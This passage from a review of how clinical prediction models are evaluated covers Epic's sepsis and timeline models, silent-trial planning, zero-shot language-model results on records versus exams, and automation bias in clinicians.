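Both the patients and the feed were new that year, so comparing its result with the previous year's would not have separated the effects of the two changes. After the year ended, the researchers therefore extracted the same patients' records again from the research database. This gave them three sets of results for one unchanged model. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so lower is better.

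| Patients and data source | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in the year, and the last two only in the data source. The total loss in AUROC therefore splits into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011.

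The change of year slightly improved the model's ranking of patients, even though the second year fell in the pandemic. The live feed caused all of the loss in ranking performance. But the change of year caused most of the deterioration in the Brier score, accounting for 0.023 of it, compared with only 0.003 for the feed.

The AUROC result is uncertain because only 188 of the 26,864 stays in the second year involved the infection. The 95% confidence interval for the total loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no loss, or one five times as large as estimated. The study also covers only one model at one hospital. Its method of extracting the same patients' data twice is more useful to other hospitals than its estimate of the gap.

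Other measures were less reassuring than the small change in AUROC. At the alert threshold the researchers had set using scores from 2018–19, PPV fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, or from 27 false alerts per true alert to 37. Giving every patient the average risk of 0.7% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.007, far better than the model's 0.189, although Ötles and colleagues call the model's calibration fair. They calculated the model's Brier score from each patient's highest score during the stay, which exaggerates the error, but those scores were clearly not usable as probabilities.

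The researchers looked for faults in the feed by replacing one group of inputs at a time with the database's version. Correcting the record of medications from earlier stays helped most, raising the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the study. Some faults were simple to repair. For example, the two systems processed the same location codes differently, and the live feed could be changed to process them the way the database did.

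Other differences arise because the record changes. Doctors cancel orders, treatment dates move, and the flag that marks a blood result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. The database contains the final version, which nobody had when the model ran. In those cases, the better performance on stored records was never achievable in practice. The team responded by choosing inputs that change less, such as doses nurses had given instead of doses doctors had ordered.

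### Epic's sepsis model at other hospitals

At Michigan, Epic's first sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and a PPV of only 12% at the hospital's alert threshold. In *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined this result with other published tests, covering 922,754 patients in all. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% CI 0.61 to 0.70).

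The pooled figure is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. Results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and chance explains almost none of that variation. The evidence is also narrow despite the large number of patients, because nine of the 11 results came from one hospital network and the other two from Michigan.

The definition of sepsis matters too. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the first version, at the top of Epic's range. Wong and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at four health systems that later ran it silently while testing its successor.

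Epic's figures are not always too high. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for its general deterioration index, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. But for its end-of-life index, the pooled figure was 0.76, compared with 0.89 from Epic's sites.

Epic replied that the review mostly covered first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. A spokesperson said that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital and that four health systems had independently validated it. Epic is right about sepsis, since all three studies in the review's sepsis section tested the first version. But by Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used that version, and 95 used the second.

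The validation that Epic mentioned is the study by Wong and colleagues, which covered 227,091 encounters. Each health system had first fine-tuned the second version on its own past patients. The table shows the results at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system. A PPV converts into false alerts per true alert with the formula

(1 − PPV) / PPV.

| Health system | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians acted | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
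|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% | 6.7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% | 2.8 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% | 4.0 |

The second version did better than the first at all four. Each hospital still needs to set its own threshold, because a hospital like Michigan's that copied Emory's setting of 37 would miss many more patients than it expected.

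Wong and colleagues attribute some of the variation to where sepsis begins. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay tends to be more complex and harder to predict.

The third column of the table includes only scores from before clinicians first ordered an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture. With this restriction, the AUROC fell by at most 0.03, whereas the first version's had dropped to 0.47 in a similar test at Michigan. At Oregon, the median lead over clinicians was 3.4 hours, but for a quarter of the correctly flagged patients it was practically zero.

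Mass General Brigham's silent trial gave a less clear answer. Dutta and colleagues found no loss when they kept only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They still conclude that performance before recognition did not degrade significantly. A measure of precision did rise in the same analysis, but precision also rises when sepsis is more common among the remaining patients, so it doesn't cancel out the fall in AUROC. It is still unclear whether the second version depends on lactate orders.

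The four-system study's results may look better than another hospital's would, for three reasons. First, clinicians saw the alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis used to judge the model, so some alerts may have been counted as correct partly because doctors acted on them. A silent trial avoids this, but the hospitals relied on sepsis alerts and didn't want to turn them off. Wong and colleagues note that recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

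Second, the model is unreliable in the first hour after arrival unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, sensitivity there drops from 60% to about 42%. An early warning could have done little for these patients, who were septic almost on arrival, but a hospital shouldn't expect the model to find them. Third, all four hospital systems had fine-tuned the model, so the study can't show how it performs without fine-tuning.

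The choice of patients can also make a model look more accurate. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Many of these patients are easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for its wards.

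### One score per patient or one per prediction

Epic's sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for two days gets nearly 200. Most published tests reduce these to a single score per patient, usually the highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested what difference this makes, using 31,951 hospitalisations at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area, where the model's second version was running silently without local training.

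The patient-level analysis used one score per patient: the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. In the prediction-level analysis, the researchers took the highest score of the past two hours at each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The AUROC averaged over all hours was 0.62.

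The proportion of false alerts depended on whether the model was scored per patient or per prediction. At a threshold of 25, the positive predictive value was 14.5% per patient, or about 6 false alerts for each true one, and about 4% per prediction, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

One set of alerts can produce two results. Suppose a patient's score is above the threshold for four hours after arrival, falls below it, and rises above it again for the last two hours before sepsis begins on the second day. Five other patients never develop sepsis, but each scores above the threshold for four hours.

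| | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted per patient | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Counted per hour | 2 | 24 | 8% |

The hourly count includes the first patient's four early alerts, which came too long before sepsis to be correct. The patient-level count excludes them, and it counts each false alarm once, however long it lasts.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method also inflates the AUROC, because it uses the outcome to decide which scores count. Nobody on the ward knows in advance which eight hours will precede sepsis. In addition, half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm.

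The 0.24 drop in AUROC at Tufts is unusually large, however. In the four-system study, changing from one score per encounter to individual predictions over the next 12 hours lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.07. At Mass General Brigham, with an eight-hour period, it fell by 0.05. The lack of local training is unlikely to explain the drop at Tufts, since the patient-level result there was similar to the others.

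A more likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour and averaged them. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and scores were also highest soon after arrival. Pooling all hours raises the AUROC because of this pattern. An hourly test compares only patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time, after many of the healthier ones have gone home. This is harder, and closer to the task a ward nurse faces. The preprint doesn't report a pooled AUROC, which would show whether this explanation is right.

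Whether to count patients or predictions depends on what the hospital does with an alert. The patient-level count describes the work if a flagged patient goes on a watchlist once and stays there, but the prediction-level count is closer if every high score interrupts someone. In Wong and colleagues' study, staff would have to evaluate 4 to 8 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis at any later point in the stay, but 21 to 35 to find one who developed it within 12 hours.

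Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours, so counting every positive prediction as an alert overstates how many alerts staff receive. But when Tuttle and colleagues silenced each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. This result may overstate the harm of muting, since a nurse who has already received one alert about a patient may be watching more closely.

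### Planning a local test

Hospitals have to design much of a silent trial themselves. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare, and that papers use different terms for them. The studies above still supply most of what a hospital needs to plan one.

The team should first settle the model version, the patients, the label and the time after which predictions no longer count. Dutta and colleagues also checked their automated sepsis labels against 35 patient records, which takes little time and can catch errors that would invalidate the trial.

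**Sample size** depends on the number of patients with the outcome, not on the total. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

patients with sepsis. For a sensitivity of 60% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 369. If 3% of encounters involve sepsis, the trial needs about 12,300 encounters. Large hospitals can collect these in a few months. The two smallest hospitals in Mass General Brigham's study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, so together they would need about 20 months. Small hospitals may have to pool their results with similar ones.

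A local test needs enough cases from each subgroup. In the second Toronto trial, the kidney model's sensitivity for girls was 100%, but only six of the girls' scans showed a blocked kidney, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

The team also has to compare subgroups at the threshold it will use, because the model can miss a larger share of cases in a subgroup where its AUROC is higher. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, but at the common threshold the model caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group, compared with 67% in the older one. It ranked young patients well but gave nearly all of them low scores. Lowering the threshold for them would catch more cases but also produce more false alerts.

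**Calibration** matters if clinicians will read the score as a risk. Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and found that they differed from the observed frequency of sepsis by an average of five percentage points, which is more than the 2.9% of encounters that involved sepsis. Instead of rescaling, a hospital can group patients by score and record how many in each group develop sepsis. Clinicians can then see how often patients at their hospital with a score of 40, for example, have developed sepsis. The team can use the same data to calculate net benefit at its chosen threshold.

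Alert burden is easiest to judge as a daily workload. At a threshold of 9, the model at Mass General Brigham would have caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all encounters, or about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals. About 29 of those patients would have sepsis. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each flagged patient, the reviews would take about 42 nursing hours a day. The team should also record how many scores arrive late or not at all. At Michigan, the infection model failed to run on 10 days in the year, and most of the largest errors in patients' scores were linked to such failures.

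**A stopping rule** states which results would end the project or send the model back for repair. The team should agree on it before seeing any data, because people who have spent months on a model can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing result. The limits below are examples, and each hospital has to choose its own.

| Measure | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Scores that arrive on time | At least 99% |
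| Sensitivity | At least 60% |
| False alerts per true alert, counted per patient | No more than 5 |
| Sensitivity in any age group | No more than 15 percentage points below the overall figure |

At a threshold of 25, the model at Tufts would break two of these limits. It raised about six false alerts for each true one, and its sensitivity in patients under 34 was 27 percentage points below the overall 62%. In the four-system study, only Michigan would exceed the limit on false alerts.

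The rule should also fix when the trial ends, on a date or after a certain number of sepsis cases. A team that checks the results every week and stops after a good week will overestimate the model's performance. If the model fails and the developers repair it, they need new patients for the next test, as in Toronto.

A silent trial can't measure how alerts affect survival, since nobody acts on them. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one that matters. For a sepsis model, this could be how often it flags a patient before the first antibiotic order.

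There is little data on how many hospitals could carry out such a plan. The Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and the research firm KLAS interviewed 27 American healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. According to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*, 92% of the organisations that had deployed other companies' AI tools said they evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders reported a dedicated platform or environment for testing. That is about 12 organisations, too few for a national estimate. The 92% is hard to interpret because some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a tool fits the workflow, while others meant measuring accuracy, bias and drift over time. Most said they tested with analytics tools supplied with their record system or by a vendor. A hospital can run a sound trial with such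 tools if its own staff choose the label, the patients and the limits.

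## Evaluating language models and models that generate patient timelines

A silent trial tests a model against a label, but some newer models have no single label. Timeline models train on sequences of coded events from health records and generate possible futures for a patient. General language models can read clinical notes and answer questions about them. Both can estimate the risk of an outcome without being trained to predict it, which researchers call zero-shot prediction. Hospitals then don't need to build a separate model for every question, but developers can't have tested most of the questions that clinicians might ask.

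### What a timeline model learns

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of timeline models that Epic first called Comet and now calls Curiosity. Epic trained them on Cosmos, a database that pools records from 310 health systems. The training data covered 118 million patients and 115 billion events between January 2012 and April 2025.

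Training begins by turning each patient's record into a list of tokens, or codes, from a vocabulary of 7,105. The list starts with sex, race and age, followed by tokens for events, such as the start of an emergency visit, a diagnosis or a drug order, and for the time between events. A blood result takes two tokens, one for the test and one for which tenth of all past results the value falls in. The model then learns to give a high probability to the token that came next in the real record. It has no access to clinical notes, images or vital signs.

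*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a much smaller model of the same type. It was trained on data from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a long-running British research study. It predicts which of 1,256 diagnoses a person will receive next, or whether they will die first, and when.

A model trained to predict the next recorded event learns to predict the care patients received, whether or not it was good. If a doctor forgot to order a blood test, the model is trained to predict that no test follows. Comet's vocabulary includes billing codes for the level of service, so it also learns how hospitals bill.

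Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, discussed a possible remedy on the podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds. Developers could train models only on records of good care, so that the models learn "care as it should be, not care as it is." Someone would have to decide which records qualify. Selecting them by outcome would favour patients who were likely to recover regardless of their care. If developers instead kept only records that agree with guidelines, they would remove patients whose doctors had good reasons to depart from those guidelines.

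### From simulated futures to a risk

To estimate a patient's risk of readmission within 30 days, the model starts from her record at discharge. It draws a next token at random according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the record and repeats until 30 simulated days have passed. The model simulates 100 futures this way, and if 60 of them contain a readmission, the estimated risk is 60%.

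Another 100 simulations would give a slightly different answer. If the model's own probability of readmission is p and it generates n futures, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.6 and n = 100, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so an estimate from 100 simulations will usually fall between 50% and 70%.

Running more simulations brings the estimate closer to the model's probability, which may differ from the patient's real risk. Suppose the hospital has started phoning patients after discharge, and this has lowered the risk for patients like her to 40%. The model was trained on records from before the calls began, so its probability is still 60%.

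| Simulated futures | Sampling error (percentage points) | Typical total error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 | 22.8 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 20.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 20.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 20.0 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the sampling error and the 20-point gap. Using a hundred times as much computing removes almost all of the sampling error but reduces the total error by less than one point.

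The gap can also come from the effects of treatment. A timeline model trained on the pneumonia records described earlier would not show what happens to patients with asthma if a hospital sends them home, however many timelines it generated.

Adding a drug order to the record and running the simulation again doesn't solve this, because the new futures describe patients whose doctors chose to prescribe the drug. Waxler and colleagues list such what-if questions as future work, and Shmatko and colleagues warn against reading Delphi-2M's associations as causes. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, has been less cautious, telling customers that Curiosity can offer possible answers "even when there's no published study to review", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Her claim may be true for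 forecasts under usual care, but choosing between treatments calls for more caution when no study exists, because there is no trial to check the answer against.

Counting simulated futures works especially badly for rare outcomes. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an outcome that affects one patient in 10,000. A patient with ten times the average risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the outcome in each simulation. The probability that it never appears in 100 simulations is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so she will usually score zero, as most patients do.

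Solo and colleagues propose using the probabilities that the model calculates along the way. One of their methods, REACH, generates a future in which the outcome can't occur, but records the probability pₜ that it would have occurred at each step t. The risk from that future is

1 − ∏(1 − pₜ).

If the probabilities at three steps were 1%, 2% and 5% and zero elsewhere, the risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or 7.8%, whereas simple counting would give either 0 or 1. In tests on 11 outcomes, REACH and a related method matched the accuracy of 100 ordinary simulations while typically generating about a third as many tokens, and less than an eightieth as many for the rarest outcomes. These savings matter because reproducing one published set of predictions took more than 1,500 hours on a high-end graphics processor. But both methods are only better ways of finding the model's own probability, so they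 do not change the 20-point gap in the example.

### The Stanford commentary and its five checks

In January 2026, three researchers with Stanford ties published a commentary in *Nature Medicine* on how to read such results. Bedi, Fries and Shah (2026), in *How to interpret ‘zero-shot’ results from generative EHR models*, argue that timeline models are simulators, and that the frequencies they produce are not necessarily real-world probabilities. Their own summary, Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), lists five things that developers should report:

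1. performance on rare and common events separately
2. calibration
3. how often the model fails to complete a timeline
4. whether predictions rely on administrative shortcuts, such as discharge codes
5. performance on a fundamentally different population, without retraining

Every risk model learns frequencies from past records, so calling timeline models simulators marks a difference of degree. A model trained directly on readmission is fitted to past readmissions. A timeline model derives readmission risk from a long chain of next-token predictions, and small errors can build up along it. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) measured this with simulated stays for 670 patients. Even after recalibration, the mix of events drifted by about 0.04 with each doubling in the number of generated events, on a scale where 0 means identical frequencies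 and 1 means no overlap. Over the eight doublings from 1 event to 256, that adds up to about 0.3.

**Rare and common events.** Comet's largest model had a higher AUROC than the best purpose-built model in four of five tests that predicted a flare-up of a chronic disease, such as an asthma attack. It had a higher AUROC in only one of six tests that predicted the first diagnosis of a disease. Each of those six diseases affected fewer than 1.5% of patients. Comet estimated risk from 60 simulations per patient, so the lowest risk it could give above zero was 1.7%, and many patients with different risks must have tied at zero. Comet scored higher for all six diseases on a measure that gives more weight to the accuracy of positive predictions, which suggests that it identifies a few high-risk patients well but can't rank the rest. Delphi-2M avoids ties in its next-event predictions because it calculates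 a daily rate for each disease directly. Its average AUROC was about 0.76, but it predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, a single blood test.

**Calibration.** Delphi-2M's predicted rates closely matched the observed rates in five-year age bands. Comet's predictions of how many office visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions a patient would have in a year were also well calibrated, but that test included only patients who had another recorded visit more than a year after the prediction. This excluded anyone who died during the year, and a hospital can't know in advance which patients will have a later visit. Waxler and colleagues did not check calibration within subgroups of patients.

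**Unfinished timelines.** In most of the tests, Comet generated up to 2,000 tokens per future, which may not be enough to cover two years of a very sick patient's care. Waxler and colleagues' general formula keeps an unfinished future if the outcome has already occurred and discards it otherwise. If 30 of 100 futures contain a stroke, 50 reach the end without one, and 20 run out of tokens without one, the estimated risk is 30/80, or 37.5%. If those 20 had been completed, the estimate could have been anywhere from 30% to 50%. Patients with the most medical events are the most likely to have unfinished futures, so a hospital needs to know how many futures were discarded and for which patients.

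Shmatko and colleagues looked for shortcuts in Delphi-2M and found a large one. UK Biobank combines hospital records, GP records and volunteers' own reports, but not every source is available for every person. In the data, 93% of septicaemia diagnoses come from hospital records, and the model predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate in people who had any other hospital record. Part of that difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but part only reflects whose hospital records the study had obtained.

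Comet's developers acknowledge that they can't tell whether its early warnings of a diagnosis came before doctors suspected it or reflected tests that doctors had already begun. The data also allow leakage. Cosmos records the day of a diagnosis but not the hour, so the developers placed diagnoses at the start of the visit or at midnight. A diagnosis made in the evening can therefore precede the morning's blood tests in the patient's timeline. The developers did not predict a disease from within the visit at which a patient was first diagnosed with it. But when they tested predictions of length of stay, they gave every model the main diagnosis for that stay, which coders may not settle until discharge. The comparison between models is still fair, but the models may not be as accurate on the day of admission.

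Shmatko and colleagues applied Delphi-2M, unchanged, to 1.93 million people in Danish registries. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for later years in UK Biobank. The loss is small, especially since the Danish data had no information on smoking, alcohol or weight. However, the UK and Denmark are both wealthy northern European countries, so the test covers only a limited change in population. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the predicted rates were right for Denmark.

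Comet has no comparable result. Its developers tested it on a random 10% of patients, who came from the same health systems and years as the other 90%, and left testing on later years to future work. Its AUROC for readmission was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best purpose-built model. The best published models in Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, also reached 0.77, though on different patients.

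A preprint by Yale researchers, *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model*, tested Curiosity on 3,000 people who had gone home from an emergency department in 2022. Curiosity predicted return visits within 30 days that ended in admission with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a conventional model. It was less impressive at predicting the whole sequence of later care, where its most likely path was correct for 45.9% of patients, compared with 41.0% for the conventional model. The researchers excluded patients whose records Epic had used for training, but the patients they tested still came from Cosmos. The training data also ran to 2025, so this is another held-out test and not a test on a new period or place.

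Better evidence may come before hospitals rely on the model. Epic's announcement, *Comet*, promises case-by-case evaluation before daily use. Fierce Healthcare reported in August 2026 that 20 organisations were validating Curiosity and that Epic planned to build it into its record software in March 2027. Epic offers Cosmos tools only to health systems that contribute records, so most of these tests will probably be at hospitals that helped supply the training data. The tests can still show how the model performs on new patients in a later year, particularly if the hospitals first run it without showing clinicians its predictions.

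### Language models on exams and on hospital records

A general language model is trained to predict the next word and to produce answers that raters approve of, and neither target measures a patient's health. Researchers have often judged these models by medical exam questions, which are easy to run and have agreed answers. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* (Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates of about 80% to 90% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models it lists include GPT-4 and versions of Llama, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

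Newer models may score higher, but the score would still measure the same limited skill. Whoever writes an exam question chooses the relevant facts, leaves out most of the irrelevant ones and makes sure one answer is right. On a ward, the important fact may be missing because nobody ordered the test, and Chandak and colleagues found that physicians often split between two reasonable options. If a question or something close to it appeared in the training text, a model may also answer it correctly more from memory than by reasoning.

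Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They cite a US National Institute of Standards and Technology finding that many evaluations of AI systems do not state precisely what they measured.

*MedJev* (2026) tested one language model, also called MedJev, on both exam questions and hospital records, which allows a direct comparison. The model had no training on the specific tasks and no labels from the hospital. The last column is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's probabilities and how often its answers are right or the predicted outcomes occur.

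| Task | Result | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA exam questions | 72.5% correct | 4 |
| US licensing exam questions | 75.4% correct | 3 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* questions | 80.1% correct | 6 |
| Admission to hospital, predicted at emergency triage | AUROC 0.745 | 15 |
| Admission to hospital, predicted after two hours | AUROC 0.742 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | AUROC 0.926 | 29 |
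| Stay of more than seven days | AUROC 0.688 | 19 |
| Readmission within 30 days | AUROC 0.671 | 27 |

The model's confidence was roughly reliable on exam questions but not on hospital records. There, it ranked patients by their risk of death very well, but its probabilities were off by an average of 29 percentage points. If 5% of patients died, underestimates could account for at most 5 of those points, so at least 24 would come from overestimates. A hospital that called a senior doctor for every patient with a predicted risk above 10% could therefore call one for patients in little danger.

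The two kinds of task aren't perfectly comparable, because calibration on an exam concerns the model's confidence in its chosen answer, while calibration on records concerns the risk of an event that may be rare. The results also cover only one model, but they show that good calibration on exam questions doesn't guarantee good calibration when predicting patients' risks.

MedJev's developers also consider a correction that uses labelled examples to fit at most two parameters and leaves the language model unchanged. This correction can bring the average predicted risk closer to the observed rate, but it usually keeps patients in the same order, so it would do little to improve the weak ranking on readmission. It also requires records with known outcomes, which removes part of the appeal of a model that needs no local training.

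### Simulated hospitals and real ones

Another limitation of exam questions and stored records is that the model's answer has no effect on the patient or the hospital. If a language model recommends a scan, nobody has to wait for the scanner and the patient doesn't get worse in the meantime. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing language models in a simulated hospital where each decision alters what happens next. One part of the simulator would track beds, staff workload and equipment, so a model that ordered every test for every patient would cause delays.

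This could expose faults that no exam can, without risk to patients. It is still a proposal, and its results would depend on how realistic the simulated patients are. Queues and bed numbers are fairly easy to model. It is harder to predict how a patient would respond to a treatment that her doctors didn't give. The AI Clinician's results were hard to trust because they depended on the same causal question, and a simulator trained on ordinary records will have the same difficulty. If a timeline model generates the patients, drift over long simulations is also a concern.

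Hospitals are already using AI without waiting for such tests. Handler (2026) notes in *Clinical AI Has Boomed* that AI drafts clinicians' notes, routes patients' messages and talks to patients through chatbots. According to Fierce Healthcare, more than 300 health organisations use Epic's AI-written summaries of patients' records. Epic reports that 68% of the users it surveyed said summaries that included notes from other organisations had shown them information they would not otherwise have found. This is a benefit if accurate. But users can't easily notice what a summary left out, so surveying them is a poor way to find omissions, and it doesn't show whether patients fared better.

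The evidence for language models that advise on diagnosis or treatment is thinner. Babu and colleagues describe it as early pilots with few randomised trials, and conclude that it does not support routine use without a clinician's supervision. They also report that models' advice agrees with guidelines more often when the models can look them up. Agreement with guidelines is a closer proxy for good care than an exam score, but a model can score worse for correctly making an exception. Their paper is a narrative review of selected papers, so it can't establish how many trials exist.

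The rules don't always require stronger evidence. Tobey and colleagues cite an October 2025 report from a summit held by the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which said that many medical AI tools fall outside the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA doesn't necessarily require proof of better patient outcomes before clearing the tools it does oversee.

### Whether broad pretraining makes models sturdier

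Pretraining means training a model on a large, general body of data before applying it to a particular task. Its supporters expect it to help with distribution shift. Data from hundreds of hospitals include many coding habits, patient groups and brands of equipment, so data from a new hospital should differ less from what the model was trained on.

Language models have another advantage, which is that they can read the description of a code. A timeline model has a fixed vocabulary, so information is lost when a hospital uses a code outside it. A language model can work from the words "type 2 diabetes" whatever code the hospital uses. *LLM Embeddings Match EHR Foundation Models* turned coded records into text and used a language model to convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. The embeddings performed about as well as a specialised model pretrained on coded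 records, on a benchmark from that model's own setting. They did modestly better in an outside group of patients, where the specialised model's vocabulary covered fewer of the codes. However, the language model took many hours to process the benchmark, while the specialised model took minutes on the same equipment.

Delphi-2M's small drop in performance in Denmark also fits the case for pretraining, but doesn't show that pretraining was the reason. Researchers would have to show that a simpler model's performance drops more in the same change of setting. Suppose a pretrained model's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.76 at a new hospital, and a simple model's falls from 0.75 to 0.73. The new hospital should probably choose the pretrained model because it performs better in both places, but its AUROC fell twice as much, so it is not more robust to the change.

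Epic's results don't isolate the effect of pretraining either. Comet improved steadily as Epic enlarged the model and its training data, but Epic measured this only on patients from the same source. The strongest comparison models were mostly sets of decision trees, which differ from Comet in design as well as in training. For some tasks, Epic also trained a model of Comet's type from scratch, but on a limited number of examples. Waxler and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much pretraining adds.

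Pretraining may also introduce new weaknesses. Delphi-2M learned which volunteers had hospital records as well as which diseases follow one another. In the Danish registries, diagnoses come from hospitals, so having a hospital record is much less informative about a person than it was in Britain. MedJev was poorly calibrated on hospital records, which shows that broad training on text doesn't teach a model how often an outcome occurs locally. No database, however large, includes drugs or blood tests introduced after it was compiled. More records of past care don't fix goal mismatch either.

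The most practical argument for pretraining is that it could help hospitals with little data. Waxler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model pretrained on 3.4 million patients' records improved predictions most when there were few labelled examples for the task. This may be reason enough for a small hospital to start from a pretrained model, but the hospital would still need enough local cases to recalibrate and test it.

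## Testing whether patients do better

A model can pass a silent trial and still fail to help patients. Its alerts may come too late, as they did for about a quarter of the sepsis patients whom Epic's updated model correctly flagged at Oregon. Clinicians may also ignore a correct prediction, follow a wrong one, or have no way to help the patients the model identifies.

Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, review a study of a follow-up programme for discharged patients at 21 American hospitals, which included phone calls from nurses. Patients' predicted risk of readmission was a poor guide to how much the programme helped them. The researchers projected that choosing patients by expected benefit would prevent up to 4,458 readmissions a year, compared with about 1,246 under the programme's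 actual choices. They used records of ordinary care, so confounding could have distorted both figures.

The test therefore has to cover the model together with the people who receive its output and the action it prompts. A hospital can show a deterioration score in a column of the record or use it to summon a rapid response team automatically. Nahass and colleagues evaluated automatic notification, which Cheng (2026) reports was associated with more team activations and fewer deaths in hospital (*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*). A hospital that only displays the score can't assume it would get the same result.

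### When clinicians follow a wrong prediction

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. One proposed remedy is selective prediction, in which the system hides predictions that are likely to be wrong and defers to the clinician, as some of the treatment systems described earlier do. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that a clinician told that the model has deferred will make the same decision she would have made without a model.

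*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. Each clinician read nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these, and each disease has its own standard treatment. The clinicians treated the first three patients without a model. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions and 134 to see only those the system had not hidden. The table covers only the predictions the system had marked for hiding, about 89% of which were wrong.

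| | No model | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

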